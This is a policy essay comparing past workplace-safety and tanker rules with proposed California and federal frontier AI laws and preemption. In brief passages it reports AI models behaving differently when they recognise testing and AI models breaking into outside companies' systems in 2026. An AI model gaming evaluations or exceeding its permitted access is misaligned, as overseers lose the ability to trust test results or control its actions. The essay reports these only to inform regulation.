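The manufacturers sued and lost in January 1975. OSHA had admitted that no plant was known to have reached 1 ppm and that everyone's predictions were largely guesswork. It expected plants to eventually reach that level for most jobs, though some would need new technology. The Second Circuit accepted this and held that the agency was "not restricted by the status quo". The judges thought the companies needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". Manufacturers had called 50 ppm impossible, then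 made large improvements within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in about half a year.

The rule also had a fallback. A plant that could not reach 1 ppm by changing its equipment had to get as close as it could and give exposed workers respirators. Even if OSHA was wrong about what the technology could do, the rule would protect workers without closing the plant. This made the case easier for the judges than the one about car exhaust two years earlier.

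The industry fully complied within 18 months, although OSHA had allowed up to seven years. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how plants sealed leaks, improved ventilation, automated processes and redesigned their reactors. Some plants had previously sent workers inside the reactors to chip residue off the walls, while others already used machines or high-pressure water. Within a year, a company had commercialised a new "stripping" process that improved PVC production and reduced exposure.

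The actual cost was $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the prediction. A little production capacity was lost, and the Office of Technology Assessment found little sign of financial strain. The rule was still expensive for the number of people most at risk. About 6,500 people worked in the plants that made vinyl chloride and PVC, so it cost roughly $35,000 to $43,000 per worker, in 1974 dollars.

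### Were predicted costs usually too high?

People who want stricter regulation often cite vinyl chloride, so it could be an exception. The Office of Technology Assessment compared predictions with results for eight workplace rules issued between 1974 and 1989.

| Rule and industry studied | Predicted cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
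| Cotton dust, textile mills (1978) | $280 million a year | About $83 million a year |
| Lead, smelters that recycle scrap (1978) | $150 million of investment, in a later estimate | At most $20 million, but most plants did not comply |
| Ethylene oxide, hospitals (1984) | $24 million a year | Somewhat more than predicted |
| Formaldehyde, metal foundries (1987) | $11 million a year | $6 million a year |
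| Grain dust, elevators and mills (1987) | $41–69 million a year, before savings | Too little data; few if any closures |
| Sensors on power presses (1988) | Large net savings | Almost nobody adopted the sensors |
| Platforms for cleaning and repairing tall buildings (1989) | Net savings of $1.7 million a year | Between savings of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

In three cases, companies complied for half the predicted cost or less. Hospitals spent more than predicted, partly because many went well beyond the rule. The other four cases do not allow a clear comparison. Overestimates were common among the rules that required expensive changes, but eight rules are too few to justify cutting every industry estimate by a fixed fraction. The agency also warned that its sample was not representative, because it deliberately included many rules that people expected to be costly and difficult.

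Most of the overestimates had the same cause. To show that a rule was feasible, OSHA estimated the cost of conventional measures such as better ventilation. Companies then found something cheaper. OSHA expected foundries, for instance, to ventilate and enclose their equipment, but most switched to resins that contained less formaldehyde. OSHA knew about these resins when it wrote the rule but left them out of its main estimate.

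The cotton dust rule cost little partly because textile mills would have bought some of the cleaner machinery anyway. They were losing business to foreign competitors and replaced much of their old machinery with faster equipment that also produced less dust, a change the rule sped up. Serious respiratory disease fell from 20% of the workforce to about 1%, but some of that drop might also have happened without the rule.

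The lead rule shows how a demanding standard can fail. OSHA cut the limit from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre and gave scrap-lead smelters five years to comply. It expected most plants to reach 100 with known methods and relied partly on new smelting technology to get them to 50. The only American smelter to use the most promising new process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The price of lead also collapsed, environmental rules added to the smelters' costs, and OSHA was lenient when plants fell behind.

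By 1994, most of these smelters still exceeded even the old limit of 200. But workers had much less lead in their blood because of respirators, protective clothing, better hygiene and a general fall in lead pollution. As with vinyl chloride, the fallback measures protected workers even though the smelters could not meet the main target.

Government scientists recommended a limit of 0.1 ppm for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. OSHA chose 1 ppm because instruments could not reliably measure less. Within about three years, better instruments could reliably measure lower levels, but the limit did not change. Even so, about three-quarters of hospitals cut exposure well below the legal limit, partly because they feared lawsuits.

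The power press rule allowed factories to use a sensor that started the press when the worker's hands were clear, but only if an independent organisation certified the design and checked the machine regularly. European factories had used such sensors successfully, and OSHA expected large savings. But no organisation offered to certify them. The likely candidates, such as insurers, saw too little business in it and too great a risk of being sued after an accident.

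### Double hulls for oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers carrying oil in American waters to have double hulls. In a double-hulled ship, an empty space separates the outer hull from an inner hull that holds the cargo tanks, so a rock can tear open the outer hull without releasing any oil.

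Shipyards already knew how to build double-hulled ships, and some chemical carriers had a similar design, but few oil tankers did. A second hull made a ship more expensive, while much of the damage from a spill fell on fishermen, coastal towns and wildlife. Advocates of stricter AI regulation have in mind this kind of gap between who pays for a precaution and who is harmed without it.

Congress gave owners a long time to replace their ships. The act retired single-hulled tankers by age and size, starting in 1995. Most had to leave American waters by 2010, but a few types could continue until 2015. A ship without the required hull could not deliver oil to the United States, and officials could check compliance by inspecting the ship.

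In 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, followed with a similar double-hull requirement for new tankers ordered from July 1993, although it also accepted other designs that gave equal protection. After the *Erika* broke up off France in 1999 and the *Prestige* off Spain in 2002, governments brought forward the retirement of older single-hulled ships. Shipowners had a strong reason to prefer one design for every route, which probably helped a rule in one large market spread.

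In *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (2011), Yip, Talley and Jin studied accidents in American waters and estimated that a double hull reduced the average size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. This is better evidence of the hulls' effect than the worldwide fall in tanker spills, which began well before 1990 and is partly due to better navigation and heavier liability. The act of Congress that required double hulls also raised shipowners' liability, so not every accident that owners avoided can be attributed to the hull requirement.

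### When demanding rules worked

These cases suggest that a demanding rule is likely to succeed when officials can measure the target, companies already know or nearly know how to meet it, they believe the penalty will be enforced, and they have enough time to comply. These conditions are inferred from a few well-known cases and are not findings of the studies that describe them.

| | Vinyl chloride | Lead in scrap smelters | Double hulls |
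|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | 1 ppm in the air | 50 micrograms per cubic metre | A second hull |
| Technique | Mostly known, with some invention needed | Partly dependent on unproven technology | Known |
| Penalty or cost of failing | Compulsory respirators, which were bulky and costly | Lenient enforcement | No access to American ports |
| Time allowed | Up to seven years | Five years | Up to 25 years for old ships |
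| Result | Full compliance in 18 months | Most plants far above the limit in 1994 | Owners replaced the single-hulled fleet |

The lead smelters had a measurable target and several years to meet it, but these were not enough without a workable technique and firm enforcement. The 1970 exhaust limits also fit the pattern fairly well, since catalytic converters were nearly ready and manufacturers met the limits late. The ignition interlock on cars met most of the conditions but failed because drivers hated it, so the list is missing at least one important condition.

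A regulator can sometimes supply a missing condition by adding time, raising a penalty or paying for better measuring instruments, but it has much less control over whether a technique exists. Nobody had reached 1 ppm of vinyl chloride when OSHA set that limit, but engineers knew where the gas escaped and had several untried ways to stop it. The smelters, by contrast, were waiting for a different way of making lead.

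### Applying the conditions to AI

None of the studies of chemicals or tankers covers AI, so the following comparison is also an inference. It includes three proposed requirements for frontier developers.

| | Outside evaluation | Security of model weights | Limits on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Yes for access and time, much less for quality | Partly, through test attacks | Not yet |
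| Technique | Known, but qualified evaluators may be scarce | Known against ordinary criminals, not against the best state hackers | Not yet |
| Credible penalty | Possible, by delaying release | Possible before a theft, since inspectors can test defences | Difficult while nobody can prove a breach |
| Time needed | Months to a few years | Years for the highest level | Unknown |

Outside evaluation comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Some developers already allow it, and an official can check whether evaluators had the right version of a model for 20 working days. However, the power press rule suggests that there may not be enough evaluators. They might refuse the work if victims of a disaster could sue them for missing a danger, or if only a few developers need their services. A legislature that requires outside evaluation should therefore find out who would do it and settle their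 liability before the requirement takes effect. Illinois has left some time for this, since its audits start in 2028.

A security law could follow the tanker example by requiring protection against criminals now and stronger protection by later dates, so that developers can plan new data centres to meet the requirements. Regulators could hire skilled attackers to test the defences, as some companies already do. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a measurement of gas in the air, because a better attacker might succeed, but it is much stronger evidence than a company's description of its own security. The top level, protection against a determined state, looks more like the lead rule. If nobody yet knows how to achieve it, a fixed deadline could pass with most developers still exposed.

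Limits on catastrophic risk meet the conditions least well. A regulator could set a maximum probability of disaster, but nobody could measure whether a model was below it. Time may not help much either, because five years, a short period for a smelter, spans several generations of AI models.

The vinyl chloride limit suggests a partial solution. OSHA did not know what level was safe or how likely workers were to get cancer. It set the limit at the lowest level instruments could detect and required respirators in plants that exceeded it. An AI regulator could similarly choose something measurable, such as how often expert testers get a model to give dangerous help despite its safeguards, and restrict access to any model that exceeds the limit.

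Such a limit would be less dependable than one on a chemical such as vinyl chloride, which behaves the same whether or not it is being measured. A developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer, and some models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The regulator would have to keep changing the tests and lower the limit as the tests improved. OSHA failed to lower its limit for ethylene oxide in this way.

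## Whether modest laws lead to stricter ones or block them

A modest first law can lead to stricter ones or stay in place for decades. The mild federal exhaust rules of the 1960s gave way to very strict ones in 1970, but most of the exposure limits that OSHA copied in 1971 are still in force. Supporters of codification expect legislators to tighten laws such as SB 53, while critics expect those laws to block further requirements. Stricter bills in California and Congress now allow a rough test of both predictions, although none of the strictest had become law by early December 2026.

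### How one law affects the next

The two sides often describe the same process but expect opposite results. A legislature may learn from incident reports where it needs a stricter rule. But if the law defines an incident narrowly, few reports will arrive, and voters may conclude that the danger is small or that officials have it under control. The experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that voters could be falsely reassured in this way, since hearing about even a modest programme made people less likely to seek strict rules.

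A first law also creates institutions. SB 53 made California's Office of Emergency Services responsible for receiving incident reports, and Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on how to implement the law, has since joined that office. Legislators can give new powers to an office with expert staff more easily than they can create one. But early practices can also last. The Carnegie report predicts that California's first decisions, such as how much detail a safety framework needs, will affect how the state manages AI risks "for years to come".

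A modest law can also make a stricter one look less radical, once companies have lived with it for a year without obvious harm to their business. On the other hand, legislators who have just spent a session on AI may want to move on to other issues, such as housing, and can tell campaigners that the state already has an AI law. Campaigners also have limited time. They give up little by endorsing a modest bill if no stronger bill is competing with it, but drafting and lobbying for a modest bill could take a year that they might have spent on a stricter one.

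Preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules, blocks stricter laws more reliably than fatigue or complacency does. A legislature that has lost interest in AI may regain it after a disaster, but if federal law bars a state from acting, its legislators cannot respond however alarmed they are.

### Small requests and larger ones

Little research directly tests whether weak regulation leads to strong regulation. The most relevant careful work may be in psychology, on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. For example, a researcher might ask householders to put a small road safety sign in a window, and later ask them to put a large one on the lawn. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence for the effect, and some results were in the opposite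 direction.

Even a strong effect in these experiments would be little evidence of how legislatures behave. In the experiments, the same person receives both requests and decides alone. A legislature has many members, elections replace some of them between bills, and lobbyists try to influence those who remain. A householder may agree to the second request to stay consistent with the first, but a legislator who voted against SB 53 has no such reason to support a stricter law.

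Past cases do not settle the question either, because there are examples of both outcomes. Where a strict law followed a weak one, growing public concern may have caused both laws.

### What California did after SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. A year later he signed two laws about evaluators, the people who check AI systems. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and that AB 1405 creates a registry of them.

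As described, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The registry bill sets minimum standards for audits that other state laws require, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Preparing auditors before requiring audits makes sense, since OSHA's rule on power presses failed when no organisation offered to certify the sensors.

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, California lawmakers introduced several much more demanding bills. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend and rename SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the bills by a writer who supports both, reports that AB 1 would lower the threshold for a covered model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ computing operations. By estimates CSIS cited in May, that change would have raised the number of covered models from 3 to about 18.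 The bill also treats recursive self-improvement by AI as a catastrophic risk.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign embedded evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

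Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the speed of AI research itself. It applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. One is a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that may go to frontier AI research. The other is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model for its own AI research, like the one Anthropic plans to try. The bill does not yet set the level of the cap or the length of the wait.

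From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could add other limits or require developers to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, reducing risk and serving customers.

A third bill, SB 11, goes further than either. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

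### Which measures developers already take

AB 1 mostly extends or strengthens practices that at least one developer has begun, while SB 27 would require several things that no developer appears to do.

| Provision | Bill | Does any developer do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators assigned by the state | AB 1 | Partly: Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but voluntarily |
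| Incident reports within 24 hours or one hour | AB 1 | Partly: companies disclosed incidents in 2026, but with no such deadlines |
| Risk assessment before internal use and release | AB 1 | Partly: leading developers assess models before release, but outsiders see less of what they do before internal use |
| State orders to suspend a model | AB 1 | No: OpenAI has paused training, but only a government can order a company to stop |
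| Cap on the share of computing power for AI research | SB 27 | No known example |
| Waiting period before using a new model for AI research | SB 27 | Partly: Anthropic will try 14 days |
| Minimum computing power for safety | SB 27 | No known example of a fixed minimum |
| Monthly reports on the use of computing power | SB 27 | No known example |

The cap on research is the least familiar of these. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for research, 35 for customers and 5 for safety. A 40% cap would make it move 20 units out of research, but it could sell those to customers instead of leaving its chips idle. If it later doubled its computing power, the same cap would allow 80 units of research, up from the original 60. A percentage cap would therefore slow research without freezing it, and the developer could still grow.

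Lifland and colleagues strongly support SB 27, and some of them have advised one of its sponsors, but they found serious weaknesses in it. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Because training methods improve quickly, a new model just under that size might do better research than the older, larger models that the waiting period allows. A developer could then obey the law and slow down very little.

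Enforcement would also be slow. Independent checks of the monthly reports would begin in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator could not audit developers itself. Developers could choose how to count their computing operations, so a company with several kinds of chip could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. A start-up could immediately use a large developer's newest model for AI research, and the results might reach the large developer.

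Legislators can still fix these problems. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Newsom's term as governor ends that month, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bills that pass.

### Did SB 53 lead to the new bills?

California passed a modest law, and much stricter bills followed within 15 months. That sequence fits the stepping-stone account, but AI models also broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026, and those incidents could have led to the new bills even without the earlier law.

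Some invented probabilities show how easily one could give SB 53 too much credit. Suppose these are the chances that a legislature takes up a strict AI bill.

| | Quiet year | Year with serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| No modest law in force | 10% | 60% |
| Modest law in force | 15% | 65% |

Between a quiet year before the modest law and a year of incidents after it, the chance of a stricter law rises from 10% to 65%. The modest law accounts for only 5 of those 55 percentage points. Measuring its effect properly would require a comparison with a similar legislature that saw the same incidents but had no modest law.

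Congress is the closest example of a legislature without a modest AI law to build on, and its members have also proposed very strict rules. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in a Republican Congress.

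People close to the California bills mostly point to the incidents. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer interviewed by Newsweek, cited the break-in at Hugging Face and said there was "more consensus than ever" for pacing frontier AI development. Mowshowitz thought SB 27 would have been well outside the range of acceptable ideas a year earlier, and that events had changed this.

Some of the stricter ideas are also older than SB 53. SB 1047 already included audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a version from that June would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state government. AB 1 has a section on a similar-sounding body, the California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that examined SB 1047 and later SB 53. In July 2025, the Senate considered a version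 of her auditor registry bill dating from that April, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. AB 1 may therefore owe more to a legislator's long-standing aims than to anything California learned from SB 53.

SB 53 was supposed to help mainly by producing evidence, but it seems to have produced little of the evidence behind the new bills. According to Bauer-Kahan's page on AB 1, it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government. Much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. Legislators could see a gap in SB 53 only because companies chose to disclose the incidents. AB 1 would close that gap by widening the definition of a reportable incident.

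SB 53 probably helped more as a draft to build on. Mowshowitz summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and generally tougher terms. SB 53 already provided a regulator, definitions and a duty to publish frameworks, so AB 1's drafters could concentrate on what was missing.

Illinois is better evidence than California that modest laws lead to stricter ones. Its law followed the template of California's SB 53 but added a yearly independent audit. The law was complete by July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, so legislators had probably settled on the audit before the best-known incidents. They might have wanted an audit even without SB 53, though.

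These events count against the strongest form of the critics' prediction, because SB 53 did not stop California from considering stricter rules. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, and according to Mowshowitz the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1, so neither bill is a fringe proposal. But both could still fail, as SB 1047 did when Newsom vetoed it after it passed the legislature.

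Even if modest laws lead to stricter ones, they may do so too slowly. In their median forecasts, Lifland and colleagues expect an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. California bills normally take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. Without that vote, SB 27's limits could start in 2028, after the event that its supporters most want to slow down. People who expect slower progress have less reason to worry about passing a modest law first.

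### What Congress might allow states to do

Congress could turn a modest standard into a ceiling. In November 2025, less than two months after Newsom signed SB 53, Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to preempt enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). More recent proposals pair limits on the states with new federal duties.

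Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but let them regulate how people use and deploy AI. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

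Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn what is now a minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three Democrats had helped release it.

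Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with the same four colleagues. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees that day and lists no later action. The broader Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in December. A new Congress starts on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

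The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go beyond SB 53. It would require a new federal official to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Any theft of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if it injured no one.

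Federally licensed private bodies would also judge whether the biggest developers' safety work achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. California's present law has no substantive standard of this kind, but the bill's could be loose. Suppose a model's benefits are worth 500, its expected catastrophic harm is 100, and a safeguard costing 1 would halve that harm. The safeguard is worth having, but the model would meet the definition without it.

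If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reports. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this clause, but the word "new" leaves some doubt about what would happen to duties already in force. The earlier draft had a three-year limit, but the summary mentions no end date.

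The bill could also cover fewer developers over time, because the federal official may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. More efficient training already lets capable models fall below a fixed computing threshold, and a higher threshold would exempt more of them.

### Why one text can raise and lower standards

A federal law can improve protection in one state while preventing a larger improvement in another. Suppose SB 53 scores 3 out of 10 for strictness, a federal law would score 5, and AB 1 would score 8.

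| | Present law | With the federal law | What the state might otherwise adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with no frontier AI law | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| California | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The state with no law gains 5 points and gives up nothing it had planned. California gains 2 points now but loses the chance to gain 5. The same clauses cause both effects, so a legislator from the first state could reasonably support the bill and one from California could reasonably oppose it.

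Whether the federal law is better for California depends on how likely the stricter state law is. If AB 1 passes and survives in court with probability p, California's expected score without the federal law is

3 + 5p

which is more than 5 whenever p is above 40%. Before the incidents of 2026, somebody might have put the chance well below that and welcomed the federal bill. Support from the attorney general and the speaker probably makes preemption more costly now than it was when the draft appeared in June.

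The state with no law may also gain less than the table suggests. A developer usually trains one model and runs one safety programme for the whole country, so the strictest large state can affect practice everywhere. If California adopted AB 1, people in other states would probably get much of the benefit without passing anything. Preemption would therefore reduce their protection too. They would still gain something from the federal law, because their own attorneys general could ask to receive developers' reports and help enforce it.

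The wording of the preemption clause matters as much as the level of the federal standard. The next table compares the two federal texts as Roll Call and Trahan's summary describe them. Courts might read the clauses differently.

| State measure | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Probably barred | Barred, as independent verification |
| Faster incident reports | Probably barred | Barred |
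| Orders to suspend a model | Probably barred for training, less clearly for release | Not clearly barred |
| Caps on computing power for AI research | Barred | Not clearly barred |
| Rules for companies that use AI, such as employers | Allowed | Allowed |

The FRONTIER Act would block much of AB 1 but might leave SB 27's main limits in place, although they are stricter than AB 1. Its ban on state laws covers only the subjects that the Act itself regulates, and the Act sets no limits on research. The Great American AI Act draft would bar states from regulating model development in general, including parts of it for which the draft sets no federal rules.

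A uniform federal law would spare developers from following several sets of deadlines and definitions, and federal officials can use classified information that states lack. But Congress can have most of these advantages without permanently banning stricter state rules. It could set a federal minimum and let states exceed it, or let the ban expire unless federal officials keep the standard up to date.

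Congress took a middle course with cars. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own exhaust limits for new cars, but California can seek permission to set stricter ones, which other states may copy. Manufacturers then face at most two standards instead of fifty, and one state can still show that a stricter rule works. For AI, permission would have to come quickly to be useful, and it would depend on federal officials who may not want California to go first.
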